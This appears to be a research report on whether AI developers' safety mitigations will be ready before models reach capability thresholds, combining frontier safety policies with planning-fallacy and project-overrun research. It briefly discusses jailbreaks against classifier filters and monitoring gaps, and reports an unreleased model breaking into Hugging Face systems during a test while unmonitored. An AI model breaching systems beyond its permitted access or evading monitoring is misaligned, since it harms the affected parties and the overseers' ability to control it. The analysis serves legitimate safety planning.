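# Will AI Safety Mitigations Be Ready When Capability Thresholds Are Reached?

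## What companies promised, and what "ready on schedule" means

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier AI developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each has published a frontier safety policy, which names dangerous abilities a future model might have and the protections the company plans to have in place by the time one does. These protections, or mitigations, include filters that block dangerous requests, security against model theft, and monitoring of what the model does. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

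All three rest on if-then commitments, promises of the form "if a model can do X, then protection Y will be in place before we go on". People who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still agree to such a promise, and nobody has to pay for protection against abilities that no model has. But the promise commits the company to a deadline without a date. Protection Y can take months or years to build, and it has to be finished before a model can do X.

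### From a dangerous ability to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, first has the company choose which AI abilities to track. It chooses those that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It currently tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

Staff then test a version of each new model that hardly ever refuses, and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would try to get the same. Each automated test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger protection. OpenAI has two such levels. "High" means the model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" means it opens a new route.

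When a model scores high, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and declares the threshold crossed, declares it not crossed, or asks for slower work such as laboratory studies. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report covering the ways the harm could happen, the safeguard against each, and how well each safeguard works. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A committee of OpenAI's board can review that decision, and the full board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, with board approval in some cases.

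A group of people judges whether a model has reached a threshold, using evidence that OpenAI itself treats as a lower bound on what the model can do. The deadline for a mitigation is therefore rather unclear, even after it has arrived.

### One row of a policy: biological weapons

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, has a table with one row per threshold. The first row covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential and then use it. For these models, Anthropic promises to maintain its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections or stronger ones.

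The filters in that package are "classifier guards", separate models that read the user's questions and the main model's answers. In an October 2024 plan on Anthropic's policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), the classifier rescores each answer as the main model writes it. Afterwards, a model that is cheap to run scans the conversations again and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. Anthropic now promises classifier guards at least as robust as its first ones, the original Constitutional Classifiers.

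Access controls let Anthropic vet legitimate users who need answers that the filters would block, and then exempt them. Hired attackers and bounty hunters look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the protections. Security protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without filters, so the October 2024 plan called for several people to authorise any access to them, and for fake weights as bait for intruders.

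OpenAI's matching row is similar. A model reaches its High threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI requires security controls at that level, and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company.

### Ready before what?

The policies differ more on when a mitigation must be in place. A company could require protection before it trains a model further, before its own staff use the model widely, or only before customers get it. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework uses a "safety case", a written argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

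| | Further training or development | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No unconditional gate. Promises to delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors | Same two scenarios. Publishes an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | ASL-3 protections or stronger at the biological threshold above |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Security controls at High. Full safeguards at Critical | Safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use, at High in cybersecurity | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, at High |
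| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Recommended security levels for model weights | Safety case before large-scale use, for thresholds on automated AI research | Safety case before external launch |

OpenAI's strictest commitment covered models at the Critical threshold of its Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 the company had not yet worked out what safeguards such a model would need, and wrote that it would halt further development until it had. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, identified the missing standard as a weakness. The Critical threshold was still in use in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the first model at that level and said that the model needed stronger safeguards both during development and before release. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for every stage: sealed test environments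 during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and defences against misuse and misalignment at release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety measures. The February 2026 rewrite withdrew that unconditional pledge and separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

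Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. This has some value, but an outsider can't use it to check whether a company is on schedule.

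### Gates and goals

Some of these promises are gates, meaning the company says it will not take a certain step until the protection is in place. OpenAI's rule for releasing a High model is one. Others are public goals, such as those in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety projects that the company grades itself and describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a typical goal. In February 2026 the company set out to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It said it had "moderate confidence" of success.

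A company that misses a goal suffers some embarrassment, but missing a gate is supposed to stop a product. Companies mostly impose these gates on themselves, though. Anthropic (2026) called its policy a "voluntary framework" when it announced the rewrite. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, as long as it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

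Some of these commitments are now covered by law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it or face civil penalties. The RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, and the EU act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Because SB 53 mainly requires a company to follow its own framework, a court would probably not treat a stated goal as a binding commitment. Anthropic also uses separate documents to comply with SB 53, so it is doubtful that a regulator could enforce the Responsible Scaling Policy itself.

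### Two clocks

Every if-then commitment sets up a race to finish the mitigation before models improve enough to reach the threshold.

The deadline for a safety mitigation is a level of model capability, so unlike the fixed deadline in most engineering projects, it can move closer while the work is under way. Its timing is largely controlled by colleagues who are trying to improve the models as fast as they can, not by the people building the mitigation. A safety team can therefore meet every milestone in its plan and still finish after a model has reached the threshold.

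Anthropic came close to being an example in 2026. Its policy has a threshold for AI that can replace its researchers or roughly double the pace of AI progress. One mitigation planned for that threshold, the jailbreak-finding method from the Roadmap, was due on 1 January 2027. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic first told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and then, on 10 November, that it had met it. If the jailbreak project had finished on its target date, which was not tied to when the threshold would be met, it would have finished more than seven weeks after that announcement. It finished early, on 6 October.

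In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, it determined that Astra, a model still in development, might already have Critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as future work.

A company can also slow development or delay release to give safety work more time. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it strengthened monitoring and security. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a related step on 30 November: Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures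 could keep up. Delaying a release gives a company more time to prepare for misuse by customers, but it does less to address the risks of a model already running inside the company.

Safety work and capability development also compete for resources. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, and said that securing its research systems had brought great cost and delay to frontier research. A manager who wants the next model sooner therefore has a reason to want less monitoring and security.

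### Designed, switched on, shown to work

"Ready" can mean several things, and companies gain a lot of room if nobody says which. It helps to separate three grades.

A mitigation is **designed** when there is a worked-out plan for it, perhaps with parts already built. The ASL-3 safeguards Anthropic described in October 2024 were at this grade. The company called the plan non-binding and wrote that its teams were still developing and building the system.

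It is **switched on** when it runs on the models and activities it is supposed to cover. Mitigations tend to miss this grade because their coverage is incomplete. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal coding agents and main training runs for some time, but had not extended the monitoring to every run in which a model used tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what it could do.

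A safeguard is **shown to work** when someone has tested it in the running system against the attacks or failures it exists to stop, and it has met a standard fixed in advance. OpenAI's framework asks staff to identify, for every safeguard, a way to measure its effectiveness and a level it has to reach. Practice is less consistent. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This large improvement is evidence that the safeguards work, but OpenAI gave no pass mark, so readers have to trust its judgment that 91.5%, together with the other layers of defence, is enough.

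A mitigation can also lose this grade. Anthropic says it can make no guarantees against attackers who keep adapting. If a new jailbreak worked reliably against a filter, the filter would count only as switched on until someone repaired and retested it.

A mitigation is **late** if a model reaches the capability threshold before anyone has shown the mitigation to work. If the model reaches the threshold on date *T* and the mitigation passes its test on a later date *M*, the mitigation is *M* − *T* days late. Nobody knows either date in advance, so a planner needs the probability that *M* will be later than *T*.

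This definition is stricter than most of the companies' own rules. Suppose OpenAI finishes a model with High biological capability, withholds it from customers for two months while the safeguards team finishes its work, and then releases it. OpenAI has kept its promise and the public was never exposed through the product, but by this definition the mitigation was two months late. The stricter definition is more useful for planning because it counts the days when a company's safety depends on its willingness to hold back a finished model.

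Public records usually make *T* look later than it was. A model has an ability before testers find it, and testers find it before the company announces it, so calculating lateness from announcements tends to underestimate it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an exception, because the company counts it as met if it merely expects the doubling of progress. Anthropic based its November announcement on what it expected of future models. In the system card for its newest model, dated a day earlier, it wrote that it did not think that model had crossed the threshold.

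## Why plans run late, and how past projects can correct them

Planners usually judge how likely a mitigation is to be late by starting with an estimate from the team that will build it, and these estimates tend to be too short. Psychologists and researchers who study large projects have found several reasons for this, some of which apply much better than others to a safety team at an AI company.

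### The inside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) used the term "planning fallacy" for the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. They noted that scientists and writers do this even after years of missing their own schedules. They argued that planners rely on the details of the current project, such as its steps and staff, and neglect how long similar projects took, even when they know. They later called this the inside view. Taking the outside view means asking how long such projects usually last.

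Planning from the details goes wrong because a project can be delayed in many ways. A building, for example, is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather is normal. Although each problem is unlikely, the chance that at least one will occur can be large. Planners often add some slack, but Kahneman and Tversky thought it was rarely enough, because people start from the original estimate and don't move far from it. They also wrote that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it.

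In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, he had everyone write down how long the draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox knew all this when he wrote down his own estimate of about two years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but nobody used the book.

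Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's second forecast a fluke, and one team wouldn't prove much anyway. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) collected better evidence in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They phoned 37 psychology students in the last semester of an honours thesis and asked each for three predictions of when they would hand it in. The course coordinator recorded when the theses arrived.

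| What the student had to assume | Average prediction | Share who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as it possibly could | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Nothing in particular (best estimate) | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as it possibly could | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The theses took 55.5 days on average, about 1.6 times the students' best estimates. That average leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Just over half the students missed even their worst-case dates. The estimates were still informative, because students who predicted a longer time generally took longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between best estimates and actual times.

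In another of their studies, students thought aloud while they predicted when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, 3% were about possible problems, and 1% were about problems they had met before. Students also blamed temporary, one-off causes more for their own late projects than for a friend's, which makes it easy to treat each delay as an exception. *Backward planning* cites later experiments that found the same underestimation in personal, academic and work tasks.

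There is little reason to think a safety team would be immune. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) point out in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* that people learn to forecast well when they meet similar problems often and quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. A team building a company's first safeguards for a new capability threshold has little such experience, and long after the planned date, colleagues may still be arguing about whether the safeguards work. Of all the causes of delay, this one probably applies most directly to safety work.

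### Dates that win approval

Some low estimates are deliberate. Promoters understate time and cost to get their projects approved, which *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) calls strategic misrepresentation. One consultant recalled asking an engineer why cost estimates were always too low, and the engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

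Flyvbjerg and Kahneman argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2003 about whether overruns come from deception or optimism. Flyvbjerg argued that overruns had persisted for so long that honest experts would have learned from them. Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo replied that one can't assume experts learn from their own mistakes or anyone else's. When researchers ask forecasters why their numbers were wrong, the forecasters mention misrepresentation but not optimism. This seems to favour Flyvbjerg, though people who are too optimistic don't usually know it. By Flyvbjerg's account, he and Kahneman eventually agreed that both deception and optimism cause overruns, and that deception matters more as political and organisational pressure rises.

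Comparing railways with roads gives some support to the idea that pressure matters. Rail promoters typically compete for grants from a limited national budget, while road agencies tend to get a block of money to divide up. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that rail projects on average overrun their budgets by about twice as much as road projects. In a study of 234 projects with inaccurate traffic forecasts, people named deliberate slanting as a main cause of the inaccuracy for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Road builders also get more practice, so incentives may not explain the whole difference.

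According to the same paper, deception is more likely when the forecaster and the person who approves the project want different things, or differ in how much risk they accept and how far ahead they look. It is also more likely when the forecaster knows more about the project than the approver does, and when no particular person is accountable for a failure.

Inside an AI company, the safety team knows more than the executives about how the work is going. But it has less to gain from giving a false date than a rail promoter does, because the company's own policy requires someone to build the mitigation. The team is more tempted to give one when it competes with capability researchers for staff and computing power, since a quick, cheap plan is easier to fund.

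I would expect more distortion in the dates that companies publish.

Outsiders can't see how the work is going, the company grades its own goals, and it risks little by announcing a reassuring date. Flyvbjerg and colleagues mention computer game companies, which release titles often enough to forecast well but, to pre-empt sales of rival games, keep announcing dates they then miss. A company that grades itself may also set a late date, because beating it looks good. Anthropic finished its jailbreak-finding method early, which could mean that the target was generous, the work was good, or both.

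### The shortest estimate wins

A project can also run late when every estimate is honest and unbiased. Suppose five contractors estimate a job that will take 12 months. Their estimates are right on average, but vary with a standard deviation of three months. The client hires whoever gives the shortest estimate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the winning estimate will average about 8.5 months, so the job will finish about three and a half months late on average.

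Real bidders make this worse. Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that the winner is typically the bidder who most underestimates the true cost, and that experienced bidders bid low on purpose when they expect to charge for changes later. Governments have the same problem when choosing among projects. The projects that look best on paper are often those with the largest underestimates, a result Flyvbjerg calls "survival of the unfittest".

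Safety teams don't usually bid for work, but the same effect occurs when managers compare several designs for a safeguard and pick the one forecast to finish soonest. With two designs instead of five, and the same spread of errors, the expected shortfall is about 1.7 months. If the policy prescribes the safeguard and only one team can build it, there is no selection, so this effect causes no shortfall.

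### One late part

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, used a simulation to examine how dependencies between components could produce the few extreme overruns they had found in real IT projects. They created 300 components that each cost one unit to build. About half had no links to other components. Most of the rest had one to five links, but one had 75 and another had 25.

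In each run, the computer picked one component at random and gave it an overrun of 0.1 to 280 units. Every component that depended on it, directly or through other components, then had the same overrun. Over 5,000 runs, the total costs were consistent with a power law, a distribution in which most overruns are modest but a few are enormous.

This shows that dependencies can produce extreme overruns, but not that they caused the real ones. The researchers took the figure of 280 from the worst project in their data and let every overrun spread at full strength, so some of the result follows from their assumptions. They also modelled cost overruns, which add up across components, whereas delays can overlap when components are late at the same time.

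A mitigation isn't ready until its last necessary part is. If it needs four parts, and each has an independent 80% chance of being on time, the chance that all four are on time is only 41%. That chance would be higher if the parts shared causes of delay, because they would then tend to be late together.

This applies fully to AI safeguards such as Anthropic's ASL-3 package. Stolen weights can be run without filters, so finishing three parts out of four may give much less than three quarters of the protection.

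### A reason to finish

Safety teams have one advantage over railway builders. If a company can't ship a product without its safeguards, the product managers also want those safeguards finished and may lend engineers to help. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend creating a similar incentive in infrastructure by making promoters pay part of any overrun.

Experiments suggest that deadlines affect when people finish. Buehler and colleagues gave students a one-hour computer assignment, due in one week or two. On average, students finished after 4.3 days when they had one week and after 9.1 days when they had two.

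But people still tend to underestimate how long work will take when they have a deadline. In another of the studies, 62 students had schoolwork with an outside deadline, on average 12.9 days away. They expected to finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0. About 81% met the deadline, but only 39% finished by the time they had predicted.

A release gate is also weaker than a school deadline in three ways. A capability threshold has no set date to work towards. Managers in a hurry can release the product by accepting a weaker test of its safeguards, particularly if the company sets its own pass mark. And the pressure comes from the planned release, which may be well after a model inside the company has reached the threshold. The incentive is therefore a good reason to expect shorter delays before release, but not to trust the team's original date.

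### Forecasting from past projects

Reference class forecasting replaces the question "how long will our steps take?" with "what happened to other people who made plans like this?" Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out three steps:

1. Find a group of similar past projects, large enough for statistics but close enough to compare.
2. Work out how their results were distributed.
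3. Place the new project in that distribution.

For example, Flyvbjerg had records of 172 completed road projects, and 80% of them went over budget by 32% or less. A planner who wants an 80% chance of keeping a £100 million road within budget should therefore set aside £132 million.

The same method works for time. A safety team that plans to build a filter in 20 weeks might find ten comparable projects with overrun ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 2.1 and 3.1. Multiplying 20 weeks by each ratio gives a rough forecast.

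| Time allowed | Comparable projects that would have finished |
|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 3 of 10 |
| 24 weeks | 5 of 10 |
| 34 weeks | 8 of 10 |
| 42 weeks | 9 of 10 |

A longer plan from the team still gives a longer forecast, which is sensible because the thesis students' estimates correlated well with how long they actually took.

The team may believe it is better than average. Flyvbjerg would allow a smaller correction only with evidence that its estimates are significantly better than those behind the past projects. Kahneman and Tversky offer a formula for combining the two views:

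forecast = class average + *r* × (own estimate − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between forecasts of this kind and actual results. It is 0 if the forecaster's impressions are worthless and 1 if they are perfect. The ten ratios average 1.5, so the class average is 30 weeks. If *r* is 0.2, the team should raise its forecast from 20 weeks to 28.

The reference class should also include abandoned projects. If two more teams had started a similar filter and given up, 34 weeks would have been enough for 8 of 12 teams (67%) instead of 8 of 10 (80%). Records often omit abandoned projects. The IT database used in the 2022 simulation paper has none, because organisations tend not to track how those projects ended.

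### Does it improve forecasts?

Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1977 that nobody had systematically tested their procedure. The evidence since then is better on bias than on accuracy.

Buehler and colleagues came close to testing this with the one-hour computer assignment. One group of students only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how they had done on similar assignments. A third group did the same and also described how they might end up finishing the new assignment at their usual time.

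| Group | Predicted | Actual | Finished by predicted time | Average error in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Connected the past to the new task | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 60% | 1.9 days |

Remembering past tasks did little by itself. When students connected those memories to the new task, their predictions were no longer optimistic on average, but individual predictions were still off by as much as before, and more of them now gave a date that was too late. The students also remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline. Forecasts based directly on that record would have been far too pessimistic.

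Research on software projects also provides indirect evidence against ignoring the people who know the project. *Double Whammy* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) cites a review by Magne Jørgensen of 15 studies that compared experts' estimates with those of formal models. Jørgensen found that neither was clearly better, and suggested that experts' knowledge of context helps because IT projects vary so much. The evidence is indirect because formal models are not the same as reference classes.

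Removing the bias is still very useful to someone planning a safeguard. If the filter is ready six weeks early, the company has wasted some money, but a delay of six weeks may leave a dangerous model without the filter for that time.

### Choosing the class

The main objection is that a planner can pick whichever reference class gives the answer they want. Suppose the company's own past security projects have a typical overrun ratio of 1.1, and large government software projects have one of 1.8. The estimate for the 20-week plan becomes 22 weeks with the first class and 36 with the second, and a manager who wants to keep a launch date can find good arguments for using the first.

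There is no formula for choosing the right reference class. Clearer Thinking (2015) describes a trade-off between using more past projects that are less similar and fewer that are more similar. A company's own past projects are the closest match, but there may be only three of them.

In reply, Kahneman and Tversky propose comparing percentage overruns instead of total costs. A filter and a payroll system have little in common as software, but the people planning them make similar mistakes. This makes broad reference classes more defensible, though it doesn't determine how broad they should be.

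Other remedies limit the planner's freedom. An outsider can choose the class before anyone looks at its results. Flyvbjerg wants independent bodies such as national auditors to review forecasts, because promoters who benefit from a wrong number have no reason to adopt a better method. Outsiders may also err in the safer direction. In the last of Buehler and colleagues' studies, observers overestimated how long other people would take. A planner can also try several plausible classes. If even the most optimistic one predicts that the safeguard will arrive after the threshold is reached, the safeguard is forecast to be late whichever class is used. If the forecasts differ, their range shows how uncertain the date is.

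The objection also applies to schedules built by estimating how long each step of the project will take. The planner chooses every estimate, and those choices are much harder for critics to check than a list of past projects.

Some planners go further and say that their project is too new to have a class. Flyvbjerg calls this uniqueness bias. California had never built a high-speed railway, but dozens of other places had. NASA's leaders rejected the view that the Moon landings were unique, arguing that the basic knowledge and technology already existed. Flyvbjerg also cites research in which IT managers who saw their projects as unique performed significantly worse than others, although unusual projects may simply be harder.

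Kahneman and Tversky, however, accepted that some problems have almost no useful record, such as predicting when an effective cure for leukaemia will be found. Some AI mitigations do have a useful record. Restricting access to model weights and filtering users' requests are security and software engineering tasks with plenty of precedents. Working out what safeguards a model at OpenAI's Critical threshold would need was closer to looking for a cure. Completed projects are a misleading guide to research like that because they leave out the attempts that failed. A planner also needs to estimate the chance that the work never succeeds, as Fox did when he remembered the 40% of teams that gave up.

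## How often software and engineering projects overrun

To use reference class forecasting, a planner needs records of how long past projects took compared with their plans. Most of the well-known figures on overruns are for cost, and some mix cost with time. For example, *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a strategy+business review of a book by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, reports that 91.5% of projects go over budget, over schedule or both.

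Safety teams need figures for schedule overruns separate from those for cost overruns. An AI company can usually afford a filter that costs twice as much as expected, but if the filter takes twice as long to build, a dangerous model may already be running before the filter is ready.

### Schedule records for IT projects

*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012), a University of Oxford study of 1,355 public-sector IT projects, found that the typical project came in on budget but took 24% longer than planned. The projects were large, with an average budget of $130 million and an average duration of 35 months. The data came from auditors' reports, agencies' own documents and freedom of information requests to US federal departments.

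The 24% figure is the median delay for only the 31% of projects whose costs stayed close to budget. The median delay was 38% for projects that went over budget and 41% for the 18% that overspent by more than a quarter. About half of the projects in the last four years of the data had deep budget cuts, and Budzier and Flyvbjerg give no schedule figure for those. So 24% is a fair guide to a project that goes reasonably well, but the median for the whole sample could be higher or lower.

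*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reported an average cost overrun of 27% across 1,471 IT projects. One in six was an extreme case, and these projects overran their budgets by 200% and their schedules by almost 70% on average. Flyvbjerg and Budzier identified the extreme cases by cost overrun, so the schedule figure doesn't show what share of all projects ran 70% late.

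The two samples probably overlap almost completely. Public agencies ran 92% of the 1,471 projects, or about 1,353, nearly the same as the 1,355 in the later paper. One paper reports that the extreme projects ran almost 70% late, and the other reports 41%. The figures differ at least partly because the higher one appears to be an average and the lower one is a median. An average that far above the median suggests that a few projects ran very late.

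The 2022 paper on IT overruns by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, which included the simulation of linked components, used a larger set of 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. It had planned and actual durations for only 962 of them. The paper described the distribution of the worst delays but gave no average or median delay. It also listed smaller studies by other researchers, four of which covered 32 to 89 software projects each and found average schedule overruns between 10% and 23%. In one of the four, the average overrun was 10% for flexible development methods and 15% for step-by-step methods, and the median was 6% for both.

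The worst record is from Landmark Graphics, a Houston software company that studied its own projects. *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty* (Little, 2006) examined 106 of them. On average they took twice as long as originally estimated, and the worst overran by nearly 700%.

It isn't clear why the Landmark figure is so much worse than those in the other studies. Several of those studies relied on surveys and interviews with managers, who may remember their projects as having gone better than they did. Landmark may also have set unusually tight deadlines. A planner at an AI company should probably treat the Landmark figure as a warning about how bad one company's estimates can be, not as the normal rate.

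Private companies seem to finish IT projects late somewhat less often than governments. According to McKinsey's *Unlocking the potential of public-sector IT projects*, eight in ten public-sector IT projects take longer than expected, compared with just over half of private ones.

### Power plants and other large works

Large engineering projects also have a poor record. In a 2025 study of 662 energy projects in 83 countries, described by Hurley for Boston University, the average project cost 40% more than expected and took almost two years longer. Researchers often report delays in years, which makes them hard to compare, because a two-year delay would be severe for a solar farm but unremarkable for a large dam. Nuclear plants had the longest delays and an average cost overrun of 102.5%, while solar farms and transmission lines often finished early or under budget.

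Construction of the two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia began in 2009, according to BCG's *What's Holding Back Nuclear in the West*. The owners originally planned to have both in service in 2017, but it was 2024 before both were running. Construction therefore took fifteen years instead of about eight, an overrun ratio of about 1.9. The cost rose from $14 billion to $36 billion, a ratio of 2.6.

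For engineering more broadly, the opening chapter of *Solving for Project Risk Management* reports average cost growth of 30% to 50% in many fields, and average delays that can be as large or larger in percentage terms. It also says that neither problem has changed much in decades.

| Source | Projects | Schedule | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzier and Flyvbjerg | 1,355 public IT projects | Median 24% over for projects near budget, 38% for those over budget | Typical project on budget |
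| Flyvbjerg and Budzier | 1,471 IT projects, 92% public | Almost 70% over for the sixth with extreme costs | Average 27% over |
| Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 5,392 IT projects, 962 with schedule data | No average given | Average 80% over, median on budget |
| Four earlier studies | 32 to 89 software projects each | Averages of 10% to 23% over | Averages of 10% to 67% over in the three that give one |
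| Little | 106 software projects at one company | Average 100% over | No figure |
| Hurley | 662 energy projects | Average almost two years late | Average 40% over |

The largest recent datasets are again about cost. In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues compared IT with 22 other kinds of project and found that IT was the riskiest, mainly because of its extreme cases. They suspect that these come from custom-built work and hasty decisions. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026), which covers 11,011 projects, supports the suspicion about custom work. Among projects assembled from repeated standard units, 8.3% went more than 50% over budget, compared with 18.7% of the rest.

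A company's first filter for a new kind of danger is custom work. If its engineers can reuse most of that filter for the next threshold, the second project should be less likely to go badly wrong, although these figures don't show how much time that would save.

### Two models of the worst cases

Planners also need to know how late projects finish when they overrun. Researchers mostly model this with either a lognormal distribution or a power law.

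A lognormal distribution can arise when delays multiply. If a new requirement adds 20% to the work on a filter, and losing an engineer then makes everything take 30% longer, the work takes 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 times as long as planned. Frederic (2013), in *Top-level Schedule Distribution Models*, notes that the product of many independent positive factors may follow a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve.

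If the plan is the median of a lognormal, a project is as likely to take twice as long as planned as it is to take half as long. *Why software projects take longer than you think* (2019) explains why the average is still late. A 20-week project that finishes in half the time saves 10 weeks, but one that takes double loses 20. The average overrun ratio is

average = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ measures how widely the logarithms spread. With σ equal to 1, half of all projects finish on time or early, yet the average project takes 65% longer than planned. The average is the figure that matters for a team with many projects to do one after another, because averages add up and medians don't.

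In a power law, extreme overruns are rare but never become negligible, because each doubling of the overrun ratio cuts the share of projects beyond it by the same factor. That factor is about five in the fit that Flyvbjerg and colleagues published for schedules, which applies to projects more than 8% late, and only about two and a half for costs. In a lognormal distribution, the factor grows with each doubling, so extreme overruns soon become negligible.

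The table below compares their power law for schedules with an illustrative lognormal. In the lognormal, the median project finishes exactly on time, and σ is set to 0.56 so that the same share of late projects takes more than twice as long as planned in both models.

| Actual duration | Share of late projects, power law | Share of late projects, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 times the plan | 24% | 24% |
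| More than 3 times | 10% | 6% |
| More than 5 times | 3% | 0.5% |
| More than 10 times | 0.6% | 0.004% |

A manager can use either model to estimate whether a filter planned for 20 weeks will take 30 or 40, but the power law makes a duration of 200 weeks more than a hundred times as likely as the other model does.

For cost, the evidence favours the power law. When the researchers compared the two models on the same IT projects, the power law fitted significantly better. Their lognormal for the 1,870 projects that went over budget implies that practically none would cost more than fifty times the plan, while the power law implies seven or eight. The worst project cost 280 times its budget, but that budget was only $1,500.

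The case is weaker for schedules. The researchers list the power law as the best fit to the 962 projects, but the test they describe shows only that the data are consistent with one, and they report no direct comparison with a lognormal. Little found that a lognormal described project durations at Landmark well, though 106 projects provide little evidence about rare disasters. Under the published power law, the worst case in a sample ten times as large would be about 2.7 times as bad.

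The worst schedule overruns are milder than the worst cost overruns, plausibly because spare time elsewhere in a schedule can absorb a delay, whereas every overspend adds to the total cost. *Local network growth* (2026) models delays as a fire spreading through a forest. A late task delays the next one only if it uses up the slack between them. Delays die out nearby below a critical point but can spread through the whole project above it. That point depends on the entire network of tasks, so a manager who watches only the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, can miss the risk that delays will spread.

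The paper compared some of the model's predictions with schedules from 77 construction projects. In larger projects, a smaller share of tasks was on the critical path, as the model predicted. This supports the model only indirectly, because it concerns the structure of schedules, not the size of delays.

Cancellation can also make the worst delays look milder, because a project heading for ten times its planned duration usually loses its funding first.

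### How far to trust the figures

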